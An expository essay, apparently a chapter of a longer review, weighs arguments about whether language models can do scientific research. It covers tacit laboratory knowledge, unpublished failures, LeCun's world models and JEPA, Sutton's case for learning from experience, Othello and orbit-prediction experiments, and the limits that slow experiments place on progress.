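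Collins calls this *collective tacit knowledge*, because it belongs to a group and people acquire it by joining, mainly through years of conversation with experts who control who takes part. LLMs learn from writing and take no part in these conversations. New ideas also start in conversation and reach the literature later. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach the same verdict from written traces, such as how rarely mainstream papers cite a fringe journal. But dismissing whatever is rare in the literature would mean dismissing every radical new idea as well. The physicists knew that they might be missing an unknown Einstein. They had once given serious attention to Joseph Weber's claim that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone believed, partly because he had earned their respect.

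The physicists' reasons seem less private than this conclusion requires. The author's record, the obscurity of the journal and the pattern of citations are all public, and a model with a search engine can check them in minutes. A model trained to predict text ought to pick up style well. But knowing when to make an exception, as with Weber, may depend on conversation. Collins and Thorne do not report giving the fringe paper to a model, so their example does not test the central claim.

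Collins and Thorne tested models on a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three boxes, which hold a car and two goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch, which doubles the chance of winning the car. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. In April 2025 all 20 models they tried advised switching as usual, while all ten people whose answers they kept (out of 14) considered that the contestant might want the goat. The models missed a relevant consideration that nobody had spelled out. But Collins and Thorne expected newer models to get the puzzle right within a year or two, because people would by then have discussed it online. Optimists also expect improvement, for different reasons, so better answers to this puzzle wouldn't show which side is right.

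Collins and Thorne also make a large exception for what they call "hypernormal" sciences, such as molecular biology. Researchers in these fields, they say, agree so completely on methods and assumptions that progress consists of solving many set puzzles, and machines could contribute a great deal. If they are right about molecular biology, their argument leaves much of biomedical research open to automation.

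### What battery laboratories know

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that scientific publishing favors conclusions over the process that led to them, and successes over failures. In their view, adding more papers to the training data doesn't correct this bias, because those papers share it. Searching the literature doesn't help either, because it only gives a model better access to what has been published.

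Their example is the search for solid electrolytes, materials that could replace the liquid that lithium ions move through in most of today's batteries. A good one must conduct ions well, stay stable next to the electrodes and be practical to manufacture. The table covers the kinds of unwritten knowledge they describe.

| What the literature says | What laboratories know | What a model would miss |
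|---|---|---|
| A recipe produces a pure garnet-type electrolyte | The recipe regularly produces other, unwanted crystals as well | The recipe needs changes that nobody has published |
| A material conducts ions very well | The high figure comes from the shape of the sample | The material may be nothing special |
| Little or nothing about a family of compounds | Several groups tried it and quietly gave up | The family is a known dead end |

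Unpublished failures may be the omission that wastes the most effort. In the literature, a family of compounds that nobody has tried looks the same as one that five laboratories have abandoned, so a model asked to suggest unexplored compounds might recommend either. A single attempt at synthesis can take months.

Bisht and colleagues' own experiment measured how similar different models' hypotheses are, and did not test a model on electrolytes. But they also review chemistry research that directly measures the harm from gaps in the published record. In 2022 Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues trained models on published reactions of four types, using between 37,000 and 190,000 of each. The models' predictions of reaction outcomes were off by 15% or more on average, compared with about 5% for models trained on experiments that chemists had varied systematically. When the researchers skewed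 good data toward successes, as the literature is skewed, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes fell from 0.78 to 0.49. A few thousand varied examples, including failures, improved predictions substantially. These results support Bisht and colleagues' claim that more of the same literature is a poor substitute for a different kind of data.

The lack of published failures may also affect what LLMs propose. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 models research puzzles from scientists' own preprints and asked for hypotheses. The scientists had predicted that an expected effect would be absent in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had predicted no effect, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues suggest that models rarely propose null results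 because journals rarely publish them. But the scientists may have seen preliminary results that pointed to no effect, which the models could not have known about.

### What failed reactions taught a model

The best-known attempt to use unpublished failures is older than LLMs. Alexander Norquist's laboratory at Haverford College in Pennsylvania had spent a decade making crystals called templated vanadium selenites, and most of the reactions it tried were recorded only in notebooks. Norquist told the college that a paper might give details of five reactions when a hundred had gone into developing them.

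In 2016 Paul Raccuglia, Norquist and colleagues published a model trained on these notebooks. They had to transcribe the failed reactions by hand and, according to Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016), combined them with published successes to get nearly 4,000 reactions. They described each reaction by almost 300 properties and trained a classifier to separate successes from failures. Then they tried new combinations of ingredients in the laboratory. Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* reports that the conditions the model recommended produced crystals 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the chemists' own choices, so the model's recommendations failed half as often. ChemistryViews adds that the model's success rate did not depend on how closely the new ingredients resembled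 familiar ones. The team also converted the model into a readable flowchart and drew three new hypotheses from it. One gave an unexpected role to polarizability, which is how easily the charge in a molecule shifts.

This result supports both sides. The notebooks held valuable information that the literature lacked, since no program can learn where reactions fail from examples that all succeeded. But filling the gap took mostly clerical work. The model learned from what the chemists had done, without anyone having to put their intuition into words, and then made better choices than they did.

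The study covered only one laboratory, one family of materials and one yes-or-no outcome. It compared the model with chemists, not with a copy of the model trained only on published reactions, so the model's lead of 11 percentage points does not show how much the failed reactions helped. The notebooks also recorded things that chemists already knew to write down, such as temperature and acidity, whereas a notebook kept by the early laser builders would probably not have mentioned the length of the wire.

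### Attempts to fill the gap

One reply to the critics is that AI companies can pay experts to write down their reasoning. Firms such as Mercor and Surge AI already recruit scientists and doctors to write problems, model answers and marking schemes. AI developers publish little about what they buy, so outsiders can't tell how much laboratory know-how it includes. But Polanyi argued that experts cannot explain much of what they know, and a recent study of teaching provides some evidence for this. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of advice on responding to schoolchildren's mistakes in arithmetic. Earlier researchers had developed one set by interviewing expert tutors. GPT-4o wrote the other after reading examples of how experts and novices had replied to pupils. Novices who received GPT-4o's advice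 came closer to the experts' standard than those who received the advice based on interviews.

So companies might learn more by recording experts at work than by asking them to explain what they do. But the tutors worked entirely through written messages, which are unusually easy to record. GPT-4o also scored the replies and may have favored advice like its own, though experienced tutors checked a sample.

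Companies and laboratories can also record their failures, and private records have begun to prove useful. In *Evidence-Grounded Agentic Formulation Development in an Autonomous Laboratory*, Bannigan (2026) tested an agent that designs and runs experiments to find mixtures that help the body absorb poorly soluble drugs. For the cancer drug paclitaxel, half of the agent's mixtures performed well, compared with 17% for an earlier optimization program, though the best mixtures from each were about equally good. Access to the laboratory's own past results raised the agent's average score on the main measure by 34%.

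Public records have improved much less. The Haverford team put its reactions online in 2016 and hoped that others would add theirs. Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, point out that laboratories often have little reason to share know-how because it gives them an advantage over competitors. *Scaling Science* (2026) lists selective reporting and publication delays among the main limits on the evidence available to AI. The literature may even be getting worse. Bao and colleagues examined nearly 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences and found that the share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 but rose sharply afterward. They can't show that AI caused the rise. If records of failures accumulate mainly in private databases, they will help the companies that own those databases much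 more than they help general-purpose models.

Automated laboratories avoid part of the problem because they can log every run, whether or not it works. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) describes a visit to one at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where a model now writes entries in the laboratory notebook. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, with people still on call for repairs.

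Some of these machines are also acquiring manual skills. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues had agents develop the robot routines for an experiment on quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow, with 96 samples and 19 robotic stages. The robot's cameras were not accurate enough for one delicate insertion, so it used force sensors. The system saves successful routines for later experiments, which is roughly what a technician does with practice. Researchers still set the goals and approved the plans. Such laboratories are also limited in what they can record, because engineers install sensors for the things they expect to matter. An automated laser laboratory in 1970 would have logged thousands of failures and might still have had no data on the position of the capacitor.

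The remaining reply is that agents can work out what papers omit by trying things. This looks promising in research that consists of code. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) sorts missing details by how an agent could recover them: reading the code of related papers, running the program and watching what happens, or comparing many groups' code to find out what is customary.

It is easier to work out which analyses a paper allows than to tell which one it used. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce astronomy papers from public data. Of 13 papers from *Nature*, 11 left at least one choice in the analysis unspecified. The researchers identified three such choices in another paper, which measured how widely a group of old stars spreads around the center of the Milky Way. Together, these choices allowed twelve possible analyses.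 The agents ran all twelve and got answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years). Only one matched the published figure of about 2.7.

The paper already contained the most important information, a correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds to the stars' parallax, the apparent shift from which astronomers calculate distance. A star near the galaxy's center, about 8 kiloparsecs away, has a parallax of only 0.125 milliarcseconds. If the telescope reads 0.02 too low, the star seems to be 9.5 kiloparsecs away. An experienced astronomer would probably see at once that this affects the result. The agents had read the number but did not recognize its importance until they could compare the twelve answers. They could then identify the matching analysis only because someone had already published the result, and new research has no published result to match. The draft doesn't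 name the models, so it is unclear whether the best current ones would do better.

In biology, trial and error has produced less so far. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that laboratories have confirmed several findings made by AI systems. But evidence for the full loop, in which a system proposes a hypothesis and revises it after an experiment, is "still often anecdotal". Each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question, so an agent gets few chances to learn what a technician picks up over years.

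### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to repeat Collins's survey with a model among the respondents. Researchers would ask insiders which papers they would follow up, in the week the papers appear and before anyone has commented on them. The model would judge the same papers with access to all the published literature. Some copies should omit the names of the author and journal, to show how far the model relies on reputation. The set should include strange papers that insiders took seriously, because otherwise a model that rejects everything unusual would agree with the insiders most of the time.

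A model should not have to agree with insiders more often than they agree with one another. Bao and colleagues paired submissions to the same conference and found that two sets of reviewers favored the same submission only 61% of the time. They also found that existing models were poor at predicting scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses, with correlations no higher than 0.35, although the models they tested are now old. They then trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and in biology it picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated as more novel 69% of the time. The 61% comes from a different task, so the comparison is loose, and rating a hypothesis is easier than deciding which of a rival's papers to ignore. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn part of an expert's taste without joining the expert's conversations, if someone collects enough of the expert's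 judgments.

If a model matched insiders using published text alone, Collins and Thorne would be wrong about what the written record lacks. If it matched them only after training on their ratings, Collins and Thorne would be right about the gap but wrong that models must take part in the conversation to close it. A comparable test for laboratory skill would have a model guide newcomers through an experiment that other groups have reproduced only after visiting a lab where it already worked.

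Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose testing the effect of missing failures by training two models on the same field, one with records of what did not work and one without. Chemists have tried something close to this on a small scale. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Alessandra Toniato and colleagues, who started with a model that predicted 52.9% of a family of reactions correctly. Further training on 22 successful reactions raised this to 54.9%. Reinforcement learning that also used 748 negative examples raised it to 58.6%. With 220 successes, ordinary training on the successes alone worked better than reinforcement learning. Failures therefore seem to help most when successes are scarce, as they usually are in a new field.

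## The case that predicting text does not teach how the world works

Better records of failed experiments would help with what scientific papers leave out, but Yann LeCun objects to how language models learn as well as to the gaps in their data. LeCun developed the type of neural network that made modern image recognition possible, and he led Meta's AI research for 12 years. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he then raised about $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds "world models". LeCun thinks that text carries too little of what people learn by looking, that methods suited to strings of symbols fail on continuous, noisy data, and that an agent cannot plan without a model of what its actions will do.

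According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), an account of a talk in Seoul, Yann LeCun accepts that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But he says that most information in the real world is much harder to predict.

### A child's eyes and a training corpus

LeCun often makes his case with a calculation, which he repeated in a November 2026 interview. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) gives the figures. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second.

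$$30 \times 10^{12} \times 3 = 9.0 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes} = 90 \text{ terabytes}$$

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} = 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes} = 115 \text{ terabytes}$$

A small child has taken in about as many bytes through sight as the largest language models take in from text, and a person would need thousands of years to read that much text. LeCun concludes from this that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

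But a byte count is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A baby who looks at the same ceiling for an hour receives 7 gigabytes and learns almost nothing new from most of them. Text is repetitive too, though less so. At the loss of 1.94 that the scaling law gives for Chinchilla, a model could store each token in about 2.8 bits, which would compress 90 terabytes of text to about 10. Nobody knows how far a child's visual experience could be compressed. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister at Caltech estimated in 2024 that people's behavior, from typing to playing video games, reflects only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, 16,000 hours would come to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure. That is surely too low as a measure of what a child learns from watching, but the answer depends heavily on what one counts.

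LeCun has answered part of this well, arguing that repetition in the visual stream is an advantage. A learner finds structure by noticing which parts of the stream can be predicted from others, and a stream with no repetition would be pure noise.

Blind scientists are a harder problem for the calculation. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight at about the age of one and became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, where he lectured on optics. Geerat Vermeij, blind since he was three, became an authority on the evolution of shells, which he examines by touch. Their careers suggest that the number of bytes is the wrong measure. They don't show that text is enough, because both men could handle objects and learn what happened when they moved them, and acting on the world may matter more than seeing a great deal of it.

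Developers could also easily get more visual data. People upload roughly 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 16,000 hours in about half an hour. LeCun's case therefore rests on his claim that today's methods can't learn the right things from such data.

### Why LeCun does not want to predict pixels

A language model that can't tell whether the next word is "left" or "right" can give each a probability of one half. But a video frame contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, so no program can list every possible next frame and give each one a probability.

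The simplest alternative is to output a single frame and penalize the squared error of each pixel, which leads to blur. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to step left or right, and a certain pixel will have brightness 1 in one case and 0 in the other. The expected error of a guess $g$ is $\frac{1}{2}(1-g)^2 + \frac{1}{2}g^2$, which is smallest at $g = \frac{1}{2}$, so the network learns to draw two faint pedestrians. It also uses most of its capacity on details that nobody needs, such as the movement of individual leaves. The title of 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a report of a lecture LeCun gave in September 2026, calls pixel prediction a false problem.

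LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and training makes the embeddings of related inputs predictable from one another. In the simplest form, two related inputs $x$ and $x'$, such as two frames from one video, should get nearly the same embedding:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert^2 + \Omega(f)$$

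The last term, $\Omega$, penalizes embeddings that are not spread out. Without it, the encoder $f$ could give every input the same embedding and make no errors. Since the encoder never has to redraw the leaves, it can omit them.

To plan, a JEPA needs a second network that predicts the next embedding from the current one and a proposed action. Software can then test many sequences of actions inside the model and choose the one that ends closest to the goal. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on over a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. A robot arm controlled by the model could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, and succeeded 65% to 80% of the time.

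Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues produced some of the best evidence for this approach in 2025. They showed several networks pairs of video clips, one possible and one impossible, such as a clip in which an object vanished behind a screen. In one set, a JEPA made the larger prediction error on the impossible clip in 98% of pairs. A network trained to predict pixels and two language models that accept video did little better than chance, but the language models dated from 2024 and have had several successors.

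The argument about blur is also weaker than it was. Current video generators draw one plausible future at random rather than averaging over all of them, so a pedestrian in their videos steps to one side without blurring. But this doesn't show that they get the physics right. In 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed simple physical events and had video generators continue the clips. They found that how realistic a generator's videos looked had little to do with how closely they matched what had happened.

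### Sutton on imitation and consequences

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, has a different objection, which would apply even to a model trained on all the video in the world. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn what a person would say in a situation, but an intelligent system needs to learn what will happen. A child learns about hot pans by touching one, while a model that predicts the next word of a story about a hot pan learns how people tell such stories. The model's predictions have no effect on the world, and it never observes real outcomes that could correct them.

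Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game of Go, argued in a 2025 essay that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. Go is their best precedent. AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating expert players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and beat the earlier version 100 games to none. But the result of a Go game is easy to check, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days.

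Developers have since addressed part of the objection with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which gives a model goals and consequences and is now a large part of training. Sutton's complaint about what happens after training remains mostly valid. A postdoc who works with an unreliable microscope for a year gets better at using it, whereas a released model normally keeps the same parameters over that year and only adds to its notes, which are likely to have the same gaps as a laboratory notebook.

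Continuing to train the model is difficult because networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new material, and they can also become worse at learning. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on 2,000 image-recognition tasks in a row, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% by the end, about the same as a far simpler network. Resetting a few little-used units at each step largely prevented the decline. Companies also have a reason to keep parameters fixed, because they test a model before release and would have to keep testing one that kept changing.

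Optimists answer that models do learn while in use, because they can pick up a pattern from examples in their input. Developers can also add records of a model's work to the training data for the next version. With new versions every few months, the product line keeps learning, though slowly. This approach suits skills that many customers need, but a laboratory whose microscope has a peculiar fault can't count on the next version being trained on it.

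### What a network learned from lists of moves

If prediction taught only surface patterns, a network trained on sequences should not represent whatever produced them. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes color. The researchers trained a small network on lists of squares in the order of play, treating each of the 60 playable squares as a word. They did not specify that there was a board or which squares were next to each other.

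After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not memorized the games. The researchers trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was only 0.02%.

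They then looked for the board inside the network. They trained a *probe*, a small separate network that predicts from the main network's internal activity whether each square is empty, black or white. At the best layer, it misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the main network was untrained. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also edited the internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc with its color changed. The network's moves then suited the altered position, as they should if it relied on this picture of the board. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves proposed and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach.

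Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents the board more simply than it had seemed. It records each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and simple vector arithmetic can change that record. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which used championship games and almost 24 million synthetic ones, also concluded that such training can produce a model of the game.

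These experiments refute the strong claim that predicting sequences can teach only surface statistics. But Othello is an easy case, because the moves determine the position completely, the game records contain no errors, and the network trained on 20 million games.

The network's representation of the board may also be less complete than the probes suggest. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Othello moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often had discs in the wrong places, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to represent only as much of the position as they needed to choose a legal move. Training on moves still helped with a different task. A network trained to identify which color had more discs was right 96% of the time if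 it had first learned to predict moves, and 75% if it had not.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

The same researchers designed a test closer to science. They simulated ten million solar systems, turned the planets' positions into tokens and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999, even for systems it had not seen.

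They then asked whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

A scientist who understood orbits through Newton's law would need only a few examples to work out the forces. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, trained it further and had it fill in the rest, which it did poorly. They repeated the test with thousands of other solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. A much simpler program that started from the true masses, positions and velocities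 led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so no one could infer that mass from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two true forces from every test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other, and got nearly the same result.

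In a smaller test, three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it. They had to estimate the remaining values without being told that these were forces. Most of the estimates were poor. All three models could have recited Newton's law, but they failed to recognize that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

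### Why good prediction and correct theory come apart

Kepler could predict the positions of the planets before anyone had a theory of gravity. He knew that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus and moves faster when it is closer to the Sun. A few positions determine the ellipse and the planet's speed along it, which is enough to calculate every later position without reference to any force.

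Training rewards a network only for correct positions, so it cannot favor Newton's account over Kepler's when both give the same positions. The two accounts always agreed in the simulated solar systems because the researchers left out the planets' pull on one another. In reality, that pull makes planets depart slightly from their ellipses. In the 1840s astronomers used Newton's law to trace the irregular motion of Uranus to an unseen planet, and found Neptune close to the calculated position. Someone who could only fit ellipses would have found that Uranus fit slightly badly, but could not have explained why.

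Kepler's method can even be the better predictor. To use Newton's law directly, a network has to work out how a planet's motion is changing, which takes three successive positions:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} - 2\mathbf{r}_t + \mathbf{r}_{t-1} \approx -GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_t \rVert^3}$$

With positions one week apart, the effect of gravity on the Earth's position is about 0.0145 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). To make tokens, Vafa and colleagues rounded every coordinate to one of 7,000 bins, each 0.0143 units wide. In the half of their data with weekly positions, the effect of gravity on the Earth was about as large as the rounding error, and for Jupiter it was about 4% of a bin. Fitting an ellipse to dozens of positions averages out most of this error.

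Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *From Kepler to Newton* that the two methods compete. They trained networks on simplified orbits, varied how many past positions each network could see, and then probed the networks for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse. They used $R^2$ to measure how well a probe could read each quantity.

| Positions the network could see | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
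|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long memory the network learned a Keplerian model, and with a short one it learned a Newtonian model, which included the forces. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so a developer choosing between them by prediction error would have discarded the network that had learned the forces. This is a problem for the argument that better prediction leads to better understanding. The researchers chose a memory of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more, and they could look for forces because they knew what a force was. Someone studying an unexplained phenomenon would not know how much memory to give the network or what to look for inside it.

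The experiment also bears on LeCun's claim about continuous data. A network that receives positions as tokens has to learn that neighboring bins are close together, and in the network from the earlier study a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. When Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with plain coordinates, small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this, and networks with coordinates then outperformed networks with tokens at every amount of data. LeCun seems to be right that tokens suit such data badly. But the network was an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, and it needed only modest changes.

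Optimists can also point out that Newton arrived at his law of gravity by connecting the planets' orbits with falling bodies, the Moon, comets and the tides. For a network that had to predict all of these, one law might take less space to store than many separate rules, as the compression argument implies. Neither of these studies trained a network on such varied data.

### A different way to train on text

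In October 2026 LeCun went further and argued that next-token prediction is a poor way to learn about the world even from text. His argument starts from a finding that favors language models. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from text and others from images. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, calls the idea highly influential but notes that later work has disputed how generally it holds.

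In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) used Huh's measure of agreement between vision models and text models. For each of 1,024 captioned images, a vision model picks the ten most similar images, and a text model picks the ten captions most similar to that image's caption. The score is the average share of picks that match. Chance gives 0.01. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154, or about one and a half matches out of ten. A text model that Balestriero and LeCun trained scored 0.184 with 109 million parameters and less than a hundredth of Qwen's training text.

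The paper's text encoder was trained as a JEPA on pairs of texts that describe the same image. Two descriptions of a dog on a beach have the same subject but different wording, so an encoder that gives them similar embeddings learns to ignore the wording. Next-token prediction in effect pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation. These share an author and a style as well as a subject, and the network uses part of its capacity to track the author and style. The paper proves that in an idealized world, JEPAs trained separately on text and images would learn the same representation, apart from a rotation.

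The most informative comparison is with networks of the same size trained on the same texts. In that comparison, next-token prediction scored 0.111, so the training method clearly matters. The comparison with Qwen is less fair. Two of the three texts for each image came from an AI captioner that had learned from images, so the small model had some indirect access to visual information. In a smaller experiment, replacing the captioner's texts with paraphrases made from text alone lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. One of the four large training runs also scored only 0.121, though the average of the four, 0.168, was still higher than Qwen's score. The small model cannot write, answer questions or plan, and agreeing with a vision model about which scenes are alike is very different from predicting what happens when someone knocks over a beaker.

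Another result in the same paper supports the optimists. A recent method tries to match a text model with a vision model without any captioned images, using only the shapes of the two sets of embeddings. When Balestriero and LeCun applied it to the language model Qwen3-8B, the match was good enough to sort pictures into ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks, with 83% accuracy. Their own model reached 86%, and its lead was wider on a harder test with 100 categories. Ordinary text prediction had evidently taught Qwen3 a good deal about which things look alike.

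### Robots, cells and proteins

In Seoul, LeCun asked why any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice when fully self-driving cars still don't exist. His point was that the teenager already has some 16 years of experience of moving objects. Others have reached similar conclusions. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who left a doctorate on language models to found a world-model company because he thought the fundamental research was over. "Now it's just applications," he said in June. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss this year suggests that his judgment was premature.

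Many robot developers have combined the two approaches. The company Physical Intelligence builds its robot controllers on small language models that also accept images, and trains them further to output movements. Its π0.5, from 2025, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never entered. Leaving web data out of its training made it noticeably worse with unfamiliar objects, so knowledge from the internet carried over to physical work. A later version, π\*0.6, also learned from its own successes and mistakes, much as Sutton recommends. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this more than doubled the work it completed per hour. These systems are good evidence that a language model can form one part of a system that acts in the world, but both also needed large collections of human demonstrations, so they are weak evidence that text could have supplied the rest.

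Scientific data often suits language models because much of it can be written as text, as biologists do with cells, for example. Researchers at Google and Yale represented each cell as a list of its genes, ordered from most to least active, and trained a 27-billion-parameter language model on tens of millions of these lists. In 2025 they used it to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs. It predicted that one of them, silmitasertib, would make tumor cells more visible to the immune system, but only where the signaling protein interferon was already present at a low level. Tests on living human cells confirmed this previously unreported effect, and combining the drug with interferon increased the cells' visibility by about 50%. This one confirmed prediction doesn't show how many of the others were wrong.

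A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so it can be written as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. Networks trained only to fill in missing letters, with no labels for physical structure, learn which parts of the chain touch when the protein folds. When two parts touch, a change in one often requires a change in the other, and evolution has left this pattern of paired changes in the sequences.

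Proteins also provide a real example of the split between prediction and theory. Biologists use these networks to predict which mutations will damage a protein, assuming that a damaging mutation makes the sequence less probable. Chao Hou and colleagues reported in 2025 that beyond a certain size, larger networks make these predictions less accurately. They tend to give natural proteins higher probabilities, which is what training rewards. But when a network gives the natural sequence an extremely high probability, it gives almost every mutation about the same low probability, so its scores can't separate harmful mutations from harmless ones.

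### Results that would change minds

Many optimists now accept that text alone is not enough. They say that if video, instrument readings and robot movements help, developers can add more of them to the next model's training data, and the transformer will learn from them as it learned from text. They also say that a model doesn't need to hold the laws of physics in its parameters if it can run programs, because a dozen lines of code can correctly calculate the forces in the orbit experiment. LeCun's side can answer that this works only where somebody already has a theory to program, and that a simulator built on Kepler's laws, for example, would not have found Neptune.

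Researchers could test the reply about varied data by repeating the orbit experiment with falling stones, tides, comets and double stars in the same training set. They would then teach the network a few forces of each kind and examine the formulas behind its answers. If the same law appeared for every kind of motion, and appeared more clearly as prediction improved, critics could no longer cite the orbit experiment, which is their best evidence. If better predictors still used a different formula for each kind of motion, optimists would have to explain why still more data should help.

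LeCun's approach needs a fair test, in which a JEPA and a model built on an LLM get the same videos, robot recordings and computing budget, then plan physical tasks that neither has practiced. So far he has mostly shown that JEPAs learn better representations, which matters only if it leads to better plans. For example, each system could control a robot in an unfamiliar chemistry laboratory, with a written procedure and an afternoon to practice. If the LLM-based robot succeeded, LeCun could no longer use how quickly teenagers learn to drive as an argument.

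Researchers could test Sutton's objection by having two copies of a model work with the same difficult instrument for six months. One copy would update its parameters as it worked, while the other would keep its parameters fixed and rely on its notes. If the copy with notes kept up, fixed parameters would matter much less than Sutton thinks. If it fell steadily behind, developers would need to solve continual learning before a model could replace the person who knows how to keep the instrument running.

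## The case that experiments set the pace

An AI with a technician's know-how and a sound model of the physical world would still have to wait for a culture to grow. In 1988 Barry Marshall and colleagues reported, after following 100 patients for a year, that duodenal ulcers were much less likely to return if treatment had cleared the bacteria. A cleverer team might have planned the trial sooner and analyzed it faster, but it would still have had to wait the year to see whose ulcers came back.

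People who stress such delays can accept that AI may one day do all the human work in science and still doubt that science would then speed up as much as Karnofsky expected. He thought progress would be explosive because AI would end the shortage of people with ideas. But if experiments take most of the time, even a huge supply of ideas might make science only a few times faster.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

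*AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and changing how organizations work, which is slow. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains came in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor.

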